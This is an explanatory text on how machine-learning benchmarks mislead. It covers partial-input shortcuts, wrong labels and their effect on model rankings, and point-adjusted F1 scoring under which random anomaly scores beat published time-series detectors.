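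The same models still use the cues when other information is missing. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted every noun from the items and measured how much of each model's above-chance performance remained. On a task with three labels, for example, a model that falls from 90% to 60% keeps (60 − 33.3)/(90 − 33.3), or 47%. The eight models kept 50–75% on the MNLI-style items and 37–57% on those without cues. Keeping only nouns and verbs, which removes words such as "not" and "never", reversed the order for all seven models tested this way, with 42–59% kept on the MNLI-style items and 62–74% on the others. The sizes of these gaps are uncertain because a single volunteer checked most of the items and the hypotheses without cues were longer.

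### Scrambling the order of a time series

The hypothesis-only classifier is an example of a partial-input baseline, a test that removes the information the capability needs and compares the resulting score with chance. For time series classification, that information is often the order of the readings.

Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2025), in *Revisit Time Series Classification Benchmark*, applied the same shuffle to the readings in every training and test series of a dataset. Suppose all the series in one class have a bump at readings 30 to 32, and the shuffle moves those readings to positions 7, 51 and 88. A classifier can still recognise the class by checking these three positions. But if the bump starts at a different time in each series, the shuffle scatters its readings to different positions in each series and destroys its shape.

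After shuffling, accuracy barely changed on 38 of the 112 datasets with equal-length series for MiniRocket, and on 36 for Catch22, which computes 22 summary features. "Barely changed" means that accuracy did not fall, or fell by no more than the sum of the standard deviations of the original and shuffled results over five runs. This rule is generous for noisy datasets. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 points both before and after shuffling, a 10-point loss still counts as barely changed.

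Zhang and colleagues attribute the result mostly to alignment. In the Strawberry dataset, each series is a chemical spectrum and each position is a fixed wavelength, so the data amount to a table with one column per wavelength. A classifier can rely on these fixed positions for spectra, since an instrument in use measures the same wavelengths, but Swelam and colleagues point out that it cannot do so when it monitors a live signal. Strawberry may therefore be a good test of recognising spectra, but it is a poor test of finding patterns in time.

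Zhang and colleagues tested how alignment affects the ranking by adding random amounts of smooth padding to the start and end of each series. Accuracy fell significantly for all seven classifiers. Rotation Forest, which treats each position as a separate feature and ignores order, became significantly worse than all the others even with the least padding. A method that looks for short shapes wherever they occur lost the least accuracy and was no longer significantly less accurate than MiniRocket.

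### Multiple-choice questions without the question

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to pick the correct answer from the options alone. They trained it on the benchmark's training data if there was any, and otherwise on half of the test set, scoring it on the other half.

| Benchmark | Chance | Options only |
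|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic and professional exams) | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version with more options) | 10% | 41% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% |
| MMMU-Pro (college questions with images) | 10% | 51% |

GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong options in MMLU-Pro, and these seem to be easier to recognise than wrong options written by people. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found a similar problem in language inference, where the label can be predicted from the hypothesis alone whether a crowd worker or a language model wrote it.

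These figures show how much a model can learn from the answer options with extra training, but an ordinary model may not have learned this. Without that training, the same small model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro.

More capable models need no such training. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) used 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's examination for judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the right answer 38.3% of the time without seeing the question. It answered 1,419 items correctly in all eight option orders it was given, while chance would produce fewer than one.

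A preference for one answer position can look like the same effect. Llama 3.1 8B chose option A on 92% of the items and scored 29.2%, because A is the most common correct answer. Ovcharov corrected for this by testing each item with the correct answer in each of the four positions. A model that always picks A then gets one of the four versions right and averages 25%, which is chance. After the correction, four of 18 other models still scored well above chance, and GPT-5.6 scored highest, at about 26 points above it.

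Researchers can test reading comprehension benchmarks the same way, by removing the passage but keeping the question. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 96.3% on the RACE benchmark with the passage and 67.4% without it.

### Image questions without the image

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models on six image and video benchmarks. Without the images or videos, the models retained 70–80% of their original accuracy on average. This ratio overstates the problem because it includes correct answers reached by chance. If a model scores 70% on yes-or-no questions with images, random guessing would retain 71% of that accuracy. Another experiment provides stronger evidence. The researchers trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions with the images removed. On a held-out test from the same benchmark, it beat every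 leading multimodal model and exceeded the radiologists' average by more than 10%.

A model can answer without the image because it already knows the fact or because it has learned a pattern in the benchmark. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, separated these explanations. They trained a text-only model on four fifths of a test set, scored it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had scored every part. On VSI-Bench, which uses templates to generate questions about videos of rooms, training raised the score from 24.7% to 42.7%. More than half of the benchmark's counting questions have the answer "2", a pattern the model could learn. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions, the same training had almost no effect, with a score of 34.2% before and 33.6% after. Yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions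 correctly without the image, which points to knowledge it already had.

Benchmarks vary widely in how much a model's accuracy depends on seeing the image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) measured how much accuracy five models gained from seeing it. The gain was 1.2 percentage points on MedXpertQA-MM, a medical benchmark, and 77.3 on DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), removing the image from a new benchmark's basic questions lowered six open models' scores by 34 to 61 points.

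### Why filtering the items is not enough

Deleting the items that one model can solve from partial input can still leave cues that a stronger model recognises. Ovcharov filtered the judges' examination this way, keeping the 8,128 items that Claude Haiku 4.5 could not reliably answer without the question. Haiku's score without the question fell to 20.4% on these items, but GPT-5.6 still got 51.5% right.

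Filtering can also create new cues. Gururangan and colleagues note that if someone removes every contradiction containing "no", the word will mostly appear in neutral and entailed sentences, so it becomes evidence against contradiction. They suggest balancing cues across labels instead.

Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. GPT-5.1's score on MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark with five options per question, fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, which is below chance. The remaining questions are all ones it had answered wrongly from the text alone, so their wording may mislead it, and the low score doesn't mean that its vision is worse than guessing. The filtering changed the ranking of the models on two of the three benchmarks, but the researchers warn against treating the new scores as absolute.

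### From a solvable item to a model's method

A high score on partial input shows that the items can be solved without the missing information, but not that a particular model solved them that way when given the full input. Suppose a cue gives away the answers to 60 of 100 items. Model P follows the cue on those and solves half of the other 40, while model Q ignores the cue and solves 80% of all the items. Both score 80, but on 100 new items without the cue, P would score 50 and Q would still score 80.

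A model that answers correctly from partial input can still be using part of the capability being tested. One question in the judges' examination asks what a person under 14 may do independently. The right option is "minor everyday transactions", and a wrong one replaces "minor" with "various", which is not the wording of the law. Spotting this without the question takes legal knowledge, which the examination is supposed to test. Ovcharov found no such leak in LEXam, another legal benchmark, where options such as "i and iii" mean nothing without the question.

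*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) examines the reasoning that models wrote while answering from the options alone. Some of it was shallow, such as choosing 1.5 because it looked like the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, eliminated false options or tried to work out the missing question. When they tried to work out a question from ARC, a school science benchmark, they got the question right in 83% of the cases where they answered correctly and 9% of the cases where they answered incorrectly. This is some evidence that the correct answers were not all due to superficial cues, although written reasoning does not prove how a model reached its answer.

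Better evidence comes from changing information that should affect the answer. In language inference, researchers can keep the hypothesis and change the premise so that the correct label changes. A model that uses only the hypothesis will give the same answer both times. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) found that models trained on data full of cues could still use the premise. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended this approach and found that some models do ignore part of the input, depending on the task and the data. HANS and the new items without cues provide similar evidence, because following the cue no longer gives the right answer.

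Researchers can also compare how much training raises a model's score with and without the visual input. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 questions from the same templates as VSI-Bench. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and 18.8 without it, so most of the improvement may not have come from better vision. After they removed the most predictable questions, the gains were 17.4 points with the video and 11.7 without it, so better vision may account for a larger share of the improvement.

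A low partial-input score does not prove that a benchmark is free of shortcuts either. HANS tests a rule that compares the words of both sentences, so a classifier that sees only the hypothesis cannot find it. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) gave a hypothesis-only model one extra word, the last noun of the premise, and the model then solved 15% of the SNLI items that had been unsolvable from the hypothesis alone.

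## Wrong labels and their effect on rankings

Unlike shortcuts, which lead to correct answers, wrong labels can give a model credit for making the same mistake and deny it credit for a right answer. With the New York taxi labels, for example, a detector would lose credit for finding real events that nobody had marked. Whether wrong labels change a ranking depends on how many there are and how often each model's answers match them.

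### How label noise changes a score

Suppose a share *e* of a benchmark's labels is wrong. A model has accuracy *a* on the correctly labelled items. On the rest, its answer matches the wrong label with probability *m*. Its observed score is:

$$s = (1 - e)\,a + e\,m$$

If two models have the same *m*, the second term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other:

$$s_A - s_B = (1 - e)(a_A - a_B)$$

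With 6% of the labels wrong, a model's true lead of 3 points shrinks to a measured 2.8. The scores and the gap between them are inaccurate, but the ranking is still correct.

Unequal values of *m* can reverse the order:

| Model | Accuracy on correctly labelled items | Probability of matching a wrong label | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 0.02 | 0.94 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 0.02 = 89.4% |
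| B | 92% | 0.60 | 0.94 × 0.92 + 0.06 × 0.60 = 90.1% |

B leads although it is worse on both kinds of item, since every match with a wrong label is a mistake. In general, B overtakes A when:

$$m_B - m_A > \frac{1 - e}{e}\,(a_A - a_B)$$

At 6% noise the fraction is about 15.7, so B can overcome a 3-point deficit only by matching wrong labels at least 47 percentage points more often than A does. A half-point deficit requires a difference of only 8 percentage points. At 1% noise the fraction is 99, and no difference in *m* could overcome a 3-point deficit.

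A good model whose mistakes are unrelated to the labellers' mistakes will have a low *m*, because it usually gives the right answer where the key is wrong. A value like 0.60 needs some common cause. For instance, the model may have trained on data from the same labellers or on the answer key itself.

### Why wrong labels matter more near the ceiling

A model that always answered correctly would score 94% on this benchmark. As models improve, they make fewer real mistakes but the wrong labels remain, so the labels cause a larger share of the apparent mistakes. With *m* at 0.02, that share is 14% for a model that is 60% accurate on the correctly labelled items, 56% for one that is 95% accurate, and 86% for one that is 99% accurate. Leading models also tend to have similar scores, so a small difference in *m* can change their order.

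Wrong labels are concentrated among the items that models fail. If 60 of 1,000 items are wrongly labelled, a model that is 90% accurate on the others fails about 94 correctly labelled items and 59 wrongly labelled ones, so about 39% of its failures have a wrong label. If a second, equally accurate model makes its mistakes independently, both models fail about 9 correctly labelled items and 58 wrongly labelled ones, which raises the share to 86%. Real models find many of the same items hard, so in practice the share rises more slowly as more models are compared.

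### Ten test sets in 2021

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated how common wrong labels were in ten widely used datasets. Checking millions of labels by hand would have been too expensive, so they used classifiers to pick out suspicious ones. They compared the recorded labels with each classifier's predictions on items it had not trained on. From this they estimated how often people mistook one class for another, such as a tiger for a cheetah. If the estimate implied that 5% of the labels were wrong, they flagged the 5% of items for which the classifier's probability for another label most exceeded its probability for the recorded one.

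Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged item, or a random sample of the flagged items in the two largest datasets. Each worker chose the recorded label, the classifier's suggestion, both, or neither. If fewer than three chose the recorded label, Northcutt and colleagues counted that label as an error. On average, the workers confirmed errors in 51% of the flagged items they reviewed.

| Dataset | Content | Estimated errors |
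|---|---|---|
| QuickDraw | Sketches | 10.12% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs, 100 classes | 5.85% |
| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 5.83% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 3.90% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 2.90% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs | 1.54% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 1.35% |
| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 1.09% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 classes | 0.54% |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.15% |

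The average error rate is 3.3%. This is a minimum because nobody had checked the items that the classifiers did not flag. Expert reviewers later examined 1,000 unflagged ImageNet images and found problems with 16% of the labels, which puts ImageNet's overall rate near 20%. In more than half of those cases, the recorded label and another label both fitted the picture. If such images are excluded, the experts' figures imply that about 9% of ImageNet's labels are plainly wrong.

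Correcting or removing the errors left the order of 34 ImageNet models and 13 CIFAR-10 models essentially unchanged. The order changed drastically only when the models were scored on the mislabelled images alone. On the ImageNet images for which the workers agreed on a better label, NASNet, a large network, ranked first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones. ResNet-18, the smallest network in the ResNet family, went from last to first. Part of this reversal is automatic, because a model that gives the wrong recorded label for an image can't also give the corrected one.

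Northcutt and colleagues then simulated noisier data by removing correctly labelled images at random. When mislabelled images made up 9% of the test set instead of 2.9%, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels, though ResNet-50 still scored higher on the original labels. The simulation therefore predicts unstable rankings for datasets with more errors than ImageNet, and this prediction depends on larger models having learned the labellers' habits.

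### Hard image benchmarks

When models get close to the ceiling on a benchmark, researchers often build a harder one from the items that models still fail. As the arithmetic above suggests, this also selects mislabelled items. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, November 2026) measured the size of this effect on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, chosen because people had already relabelled all of them twice. In the main relabelling, annotators drew a box around every object they noticed, and Guo counted the original label as wrong if its class was not among the boxed objects.

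By this standard, 11.1% of all the labels are wrong. Among the images that one ResNet-50 gets wrong, 28% have a wrong label. Among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in the main group get wrong, 61% have a wrong label, and another 26% have a correct label but show several labelled objects. Only 11% are correctly labelled pictures of a single object, which are the images the builder of a hard benchmark wants.

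Benchmarks built from images that classifiers got wrong differ in how many of their labels are wrong. ImageNet-Hard consists of images that the model CLIP could not classify correctly in any of 324 zoomed crops. About half of these images come from ImageNet, and according to the relabelling, 32% of that half have no correct label among the accepted answers. ImageNet-A also consists of classifier failures, but its label error rate is no higher than ImageNet's. One annotator, who saw no model outputs, judged about 10% of a sample of ImageNet-A's labels wrong. After the classifiers had failed, people selected clear pictures of single objects for ImageNet-A, which probably removed many of the errors.

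Checking the labels of images that most models get wrong can keep a benchmark both hard and fair. Guo took the 5,735 images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers get wrong and kept the 444 that, according to both relabellings, show only the labelled class. Models not used to select the images averaged 22% accuracy on the full group and 44% on the verified images, which were therefore still hard. About half of these models' errors on the full group were on images with wrong labels.

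### Finding wrong labels from many models' answers

A question that most models fail may be hard or wrongly labelled, and the pattern of failures often shows which. Suppose two four-option questions each have a 30% success rate across many models. On the first, the weakest third of the models succeed 20% of the time, the middle third 25% and the strongest third 45%. On the second, the figures are 50%, 30% and 10%. The second label is suspicious because stronger models agree with it less.

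Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, turned this idea into a test. Item response theory comes from educational and psychological testing. It treats the chance of success on a question as a function of the test-taker's ability, θ. In Land and Bikel's version, the probability that a model's answer matches the label of item *i* is:

$$P_i(\theta) = c_i + (d_i - c_i)\,\sigma\big(k_i(\theta - b_i)\big)$$

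Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *k* sets how steep the curve is. The weakest models match the label with a probability near *c*, and the strongest with a probability near *d*. Land and Bikel estimated each model's ability from items on which better models generally did better. They then fitted the curve to each item twice, once with *d* fixed at 1, so that the probability of a match rises with ability, and once with *d* fixed at 0, so that it falls. A label is more suspicious the more the falling curve improves on the rising curve's fit.

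The test covered 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, using answers from 114 models. Leaving aside questions with no single best answer, 95% of the 200 most suspicious items had wrong labels. The test flagged 874 items in total, and 81% of these had a wrong label or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged items.

GPT-5.4 made most of these judgments by weighing several strong models' assessments, and people reviewed only the top of the list. If strong models make the same mistake, the test will flag a correct label, and GPT-5.4 may well judge it wrong too. The test also can't distinguish a wrong label from a correctly labeled question with a wrong option that strong models tend to choose while weak ones guess. Land and Bikel therefore treat the result as a list of items to review, not as a corrected answer key.

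Many of the wrong labels came from mechanical labelling rules. RM-Bench, which measures whether models can pick the better of two replies, contains a subset that pairs a very short correct reply with a detailed one containing planted errors. The rule always labels the short reply as better, even when the detailed one is more useful despite its errors. The test flagged 32% of the items in that subset, but fewer than 1% in a set of arithmetic problems. Other wrong labels were copied unchanged from older datasets.

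The audit also found that *m* differed widely between models. On flagged items from preference benchmarks, Skywork-Reward V2, a model trained to rate answers, matched the suspect labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. If 5% of a benchmark's labels were wrong, that difference would raise its score by 2 points relative to those models. The model may have seen the labels during training, or its developers may have tuned it to these benchmarks, but its answers alone are not enough to tell which.

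### Physics benchmarks regraded by experts

Current language models do well on physics problems in practice but poorly on several physics benchmarks. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (September 2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physics faculty and graduate researchers investigate this discrepancy on six benchmarks. One was HLE-Physics, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has 2,500 very hard questions from many fields.

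For four of the benchmarks, reviewers examined the questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. The model had one attempt per question on two of these benchmarks and up to five on the others. The reviewers attributed each failure to a fault in the question or answer key (a benchmark error), the grader's rejection of a correct answer (a grader error) or a real mistake by the model.

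| Benchmark | Cases | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors | Questions before and after | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 | 100 → 87 | 26.5% → 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 | 100 → 74 | 13.0% → 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 | 100 → 82 | 83.0% → 92.1% |
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 | 202 → 116 | 47.3% → 78.7% |

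On the first three benchmarks, which draw on existing exercises and exams, only 4 of the 152 failures were due to model errors. PHYBench's grader gave no credit for a rope tension of *P*/(3√6) because the key had √6*P*/18, which is the same number. A question in PRISM-Physics asked for an electron's time of flight without giving any distance or timing data. The HLE-Physics key for a problem about the angles between stars gave −√2 for a ratio that can't be negative, when the correct answer is 2 − √2.

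The new scores need careful reading because the researchers deleted faulty questions from these four benchmarks instead of repairing them. On HLE-Physics, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% of 202 questions to 78.7% of 116, but its number of correct answers went from about 96 to about 91. Nearly all of the increase comes from the smaller total. The model had also answered 104 of the 116 remaining questions correctly at least once during the audit run, so a high score on them was almost guaranteed. If the deleted questions were faulty, removing them was right, but nobody checked those 104 for faults.

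The other two benchmarks provide better evidence because reviewers chose which questions to examine without regard to the model's answers. In CMT-Benchmark, which covers the theory of solids and liquids, they found faults in 30 of the 50 questions, repaired 29 and dropped one. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. In CritPt, a set of research-level problems, they found faults in 21 of 56 questions and repaired 19. The model's score rose from 32.3% to 87.5%, but most of that increase came from the change in grading, since it scored 82.6% on the original questions when graded against the reviewers' solutions. A single reviewer handled each of these problems, so some of the new answers could be wrong too.

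### What an audit of failures misses

An audit that examines only a model's failures finds labels that lowered its score. It cannot find labels that raised it, because those items look like successes. The two models from the start of the section show the size of the problem. Suppose that whenever a model does not match a wrong label, it gives the right answer:

| Scoring | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
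| Original labels | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Corrected only where the model failed | 95.3% | 92.5% |
| All labels corrected | 95.2% | 88.9% |

Auditing only B's failures raises its score by 2.4 points, whereas correcting every label would lower it by 1.2. Auditing A's failures too would fix most of this error here, because A fails nearly all the mislabelled items, including those on which B got undeserved credit. This works only if the models make different mistakes.

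Guo's study of hard images contains a real example. One way to rescore the ImageNet part of ImageNet-Hard is to accept any class that the relabelling found in the picture and keep accepting the original label too. This can only raise scores, and the best model went from 62.5% to 70.5%. A stricter method accepts only classes that are really there. Under that method, 26% of the model's apparent errors became correct answers, but 13% of its apparent successes became errors. These changes are worth about +9 and −8 points, so its score rose by just 1 point, from 64.3% to 65.3%. (The starting score differs because the strict method leaves out images with no ImageNet class in them.)

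The bias can also favour one model over others. In HLE-Physics, the audit removed faulty questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed but not faulty ones that only its rivals had failed. GPT-5.6-Sol led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by 0.3 points before the audit and by 3.0 afterwards. Some of that wider lead may come from the choice of which questions to remove.

Reviewing every item avoids this bias but takes a lot of work. Checking a random sample of the unflagged items takes less work and still guards against it. Northcutt and colleagues checked 1,000 unflagged images, and without that sample they would have put ImageNet's error rate at 6%.

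### Repairing Humanity's Last Exam

HLE has had more repair work than most benchmarks. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) presented it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* as a successor to tests on which models already scored above 90%. Its questions are so difficult that few people can check the answers.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 questions, including those that models had answered correctly. Outside specialists judged each question and its answer, several models tried it eight times each, and a second group of experts made the final decision. They approved 668 questions without changes. For questions that looked repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections that kept the question's original purpose, and the experts chose or combined them, producing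 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 went into a separate "uncertain" set, with notes on why they were in doubt and what expertise was needed to resolve it.

Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the repaired version, and 30 to 40 points higher on items whose original question or answer was wrong. Some revisions may have corrected only the wording or the worked solution, so the number of revised questions may be higher than the number of wrong answers.

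The repair may also narrow what the exam covers. Zhai and colleagues revised questions only in fields where experts can settle the answer objectively, such as mathematics, physics and computer science. They put flawed questions from fields with more subjective conventions in the uncertain set. A score based only on the approved and revised questions is more trustworthy, but it covers less of human knowledge than the exam's title suggests.

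HLE-Diamond, a shorter, repaired version of HLE, has 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, replaced HLE with HLE-Diamond in its combined index of model ability. The same update added a private set of 40 hard questions from CritPt v2, which the CritPt team had revised. Cleaner questions do not remove sampling error. A score of 50% on 40 questions has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. Scores on the new versions also can't be compared with scores on the old ones, so anyone tracking progress over time has to retest older models.

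### How often corrections change the order

Wrong labels distort scores much more reliably than they distort rankings. Guo compared the order of models on ImageNet-Hard before and after label correction. Kendall's coefficient was 0.90 on a sample of the whole benchmark and 0.93 for the ImageNet part under strict scoring, so only about 4 or 5 in every 100 pairs of models swapped places. Under strict scoring, no model in the top ten moved more than two places.

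The physics results are similar. In Ansari and colleagues' results for six models on CritPt, the corrected scores are two to five times the original ones, but the models are in the same order. On HLE-Physics the order is also the same, except that the correction broke a tie for second place. On CMT-Benchmark, Kimi K3 fell from first to third, which gives a Kendall's coefficient of 0.73. However, it had led by only half a point, and one question on that benchmark is worth 2 points.

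This pattern would appear if *m* were the same for every model. If a question is impossible or its answer key is absurd, all the models lose the point, and their order depends on the other questions. The order is more likely to change when the benchmark compares different kinds of systems, because some may have learned the same mistakes the labellers made.

Word sense disambiguation means deciding which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence, such as whether "bank" is a riverside or a business. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) kept each system's answers fixed and scored them against three successive answer keys for the same 4,861 items. The systems included SANDWiCH, a specialised system trained on labelled examples, and GPT-5.5, a general language model.

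| Answer key | SANDWiCH | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.6% | 85.4% |
| Corrected in 2022 | 86.1% | 91.8% |
| Corrected again in 2026 | 85.2% | 95.6% |

SANDWiCH leads by 1.2 points on the original key and trails by 10.4 on the latest one. For the last correction, reviewers saw only items on which at least six of eight versions of GPT-5.5 disputed the label, so any correction was likely to move the key towards GPT-5.5's answers. But SANDWiCH already trailed on the 2022 key, which did not depend on that selection. Claude Fable 5, released after the selection, also gained 3.3 points from the last correction, compared with 3.8 for GPT-5.5.

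### Telling a wrong label from real disagreement

Experts may dispute a label because it is wrong or because the question is flawed. If independent experts who have not seen the label all give the same answer, and it differs from the label, the label is probably wrong. If their answers differ from one another, the question may not have a single right answer. If they agree once someone supplies a missing detail, the question was incomplete. For example, one CritPt problem asked for the energy of a magnetic system without saying which of two common conventions to use, and the two give answers that differ by a factor of four. Specifying the convention made the answer unique.

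Philippov and colleagues had three professional lexicographers review 363 disputed word senses. The lexicographers worked separately, without knowing which sense was the recorded label or which one a model had chosen. Under a fixed rule, a sense became the label if at least two of them chose it, and an item was dropped if at least two said that no answer was possible or if all three chose differently. All three agreed on 124 items, two agreed on 183, and 56 were dropped. The review changed 211 labels. For example, the original label for "the past week" meant a week starting on a Sunday, but all three lexicographers chose the sense of any seven consecutive days.

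Agreement between two reviewers out of three is much weaker evidence than agreement among all three. If a word has only two plausible senses and each reviewer picks one by tossing a coin, at least two will always agree, but all three will agree only a quarter of the time. Some of the 183 majority decisions may therefore reflect real disagreement. The lexicographers' overall agreement on these difficult items was only 0.537 after allowing for chance.

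Much of the lexicographers' disagreement concerned distinctions that matter little in practice. For example, the dictionary lists separate senses of "however" for conceding a point and for drawing a contrast. When Philippov and colleagues merged closely related senses, the lexicographers agreed more often and GPT-5.5's score rose from 95.6% to 98.7%. The models ranked in almost the same order under three independently made groupings of senses as under the original fine distinctions, with Spearman coefficients of 0.92 to 1.00. A benchmark that uses the finest distinctions may thus measure agreement with how one dictionary divides senses more than understanding of the word.

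Even expert auditors disagree. In the physics study, two reviewers separately classified 196 of the failures and disagreed on 56. In 34 of those cases, they agreed that the model had not made a mistake and disagreed only about whether the question or the grader was at fault. In the other 22, they disagreed about whether the model had made a mistake, and a third reviewer decided. The two relabellings of ImageNet likewise agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of the images, and they give overall error rates of 11.1% and 15.7%.

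A benchmark can record this uncertainty instead of giving each question a single label. VQA v2, a set of questions about pictures, includes ten people's answers to each question. For 19% of the questions in Guo's sample, fewer than half of the ten gave the official answer. Among questions that six models all failed when scored against the official answer alone, the share was 66%. Under VQA's own scoring rule, a model gets credit for any answer that at least three people gave, even if it isn't the official one.

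## Scoring rules that reward random anomaly scores

A benchmark can rank methods badly because of its scoring rule, even if every label is correct. For several years, most studies of time-series anomaly detection used a rule under which random anomaly scores could beat the best published detectors.

### One alarm for a long incident

Scoring is difficult because many anomalies span many readings. Suppose a pump overheats for 100 minutes and a sensor takes one reading a minute. Detector A flags only the second minute, and detector B flags only the last 60. Plain recall is 0.01 for A and 0.60 for B, but an operator would much rather have A's earlier alarm.

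*Local Evaluation of Time Series Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (Huet, Navarro and Rossi, 2022) describes two more problems with scoring each reading separately. An alarm that comes one reading too early counts as a false alarm, and a long event counts for more than several short ones. In the paper's example, a detector that roughly locates every event gets a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 0.09, while one that finds only a single long event gets a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.91.

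Xu and colleagues introduced point adjustment in 2018 to bring scores closer to what operators want. If a detector flags at least one reading in an anomalous segment, the rule counts every reading in that segment as flagged. Flags outside these segments do not change. They reasoned that one alarm during an incident is enough to prompt an investigation, provided it does not come too late, so they also reported the delay before each alarm. Some later studies reported only the adjusted F1.

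The adjustment can greatly change a score without any change in the detector's output. In an example from *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), it raises recall from 0.20 to 0.79, precision from 0.75 to 0.92 and F1 from 0.32 to 0.85.

### Why random flags score well

Suppose a program ignores the data and flags each reading at random with probability *p*. It misses a segment of *L* readings only if it fails to flag every one of them, so the probability that it gets credit for the segment is:

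$$r = 1 - (1 - p)^L$$

This is also its adjusted recall if all segments have the same length. With prevalence π, its adjusted precision is:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1 - \pi)\,p}$$

If a program flags each reading at random with probability *p* = 0.02 and anomalous segments are 100 readings long, it misses a segment with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 0.13. Adjusted recall, which counts every reading in a segment as detected if any one is flagged, is therefore 0.87. At a prevalence of 10%, the program gets credit for about 867 of the 1,000 anomalous readings in 10,000 and raises about 180 false alarms. Precision is then 867/1,047, or 0.83, and F1 is 0.85. Without the adjustment, recall is 0.02, precision is 0.10 and F1 is 0.03.

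Longer segments make the problem worse because the program has more chances to flag a point in each one. The table uses a flag rate close to the best one for each segment length, again at 10% prevalence.

| Segment length | Share of readings flagged at random | Plain F1 | Adjusted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12% | 0.11 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 3% | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.01 | 0.97 |

As segments get longer, the program flags fewer readings and detects less, yet its adjusted score rises. Many papers choose the threshold with the best F1 on the test data, which amounts to searching for the best flag rate *p*, so nobody has to work it out in advance.

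### Random scores against published detectors

In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022) tested random anomaly scores on five widely used datasets. They drew each score at random from the range 0 to 1, averaged the results of five runs, and compared the averages with the results of seven published deep detectors. The table shows the best of the seven in each column, which is not always the same detector.

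| Dataset | Best detector, adjusted F1 | Random, adjusted F1 | Best detector, plain F1 | Random, plain F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT (water treatment) | 0.935 | 0.969 | 0.810 | 0.216 |
| WADI (water distribution) | 0.855 | 0.965 | 0.570 | 0.109 |
| MSL (NASA, Mars rover) | 0.927 | 0.931 | 0.217 | 0.190 |
| SMAP (NASA, satellite) | 0.942 | 0.961 | 0.333 | 0.227 |
| SMD (servers) | 0.944 | 0.804 | 0.529 | 0.080 |

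With point adjustment, the random scores beat all seven detectors on every dataset except SMD, where they beat four. Only 4% of the SMD test data is anomalous, and the anomalous segments average 90 readings, compared with hundreds or thousands in the other datasets, so random flags have fewer chances to hit them.

*An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) had already reported high adjusted scores for a random detector, though these were somewhat lower: 0.85 on MSL, 0.74 on SMAP and 0.76 on SMD.

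The adjustment also changes the ranking of real methods. Kim and colleagues compared adjusted and plain F1 for five published detectors and three baselines. Kendall's coefficient between the two rankings was 0.07 on SWaT, which is almost no agreement, and 0.43 on WADI. Eight methods are too few for precise estimates, but a ranking by adjusted F1 clearly can't replace one by plain F1.

Kim and colleagues also compared the detectors with two baselines on plain F1, without the adjustment. One baseline was an untrained neural network with random weights, and the other, even simpler, used the size of the sensor readings as the anomaly score. Most of the detectors did worse than these baselines. Only GDN beat both on as many as four datasets, and none of the seven beat both on MSL. The baselines work because many of the labelled anomalies are sudden large values, a weakness in the data that Wu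 and Keogh had also found.

Researchers went on using the rule anyway. In 2024, Sarfraz and colleagues described adjusted F1 as a common metric whose use was still increasing.

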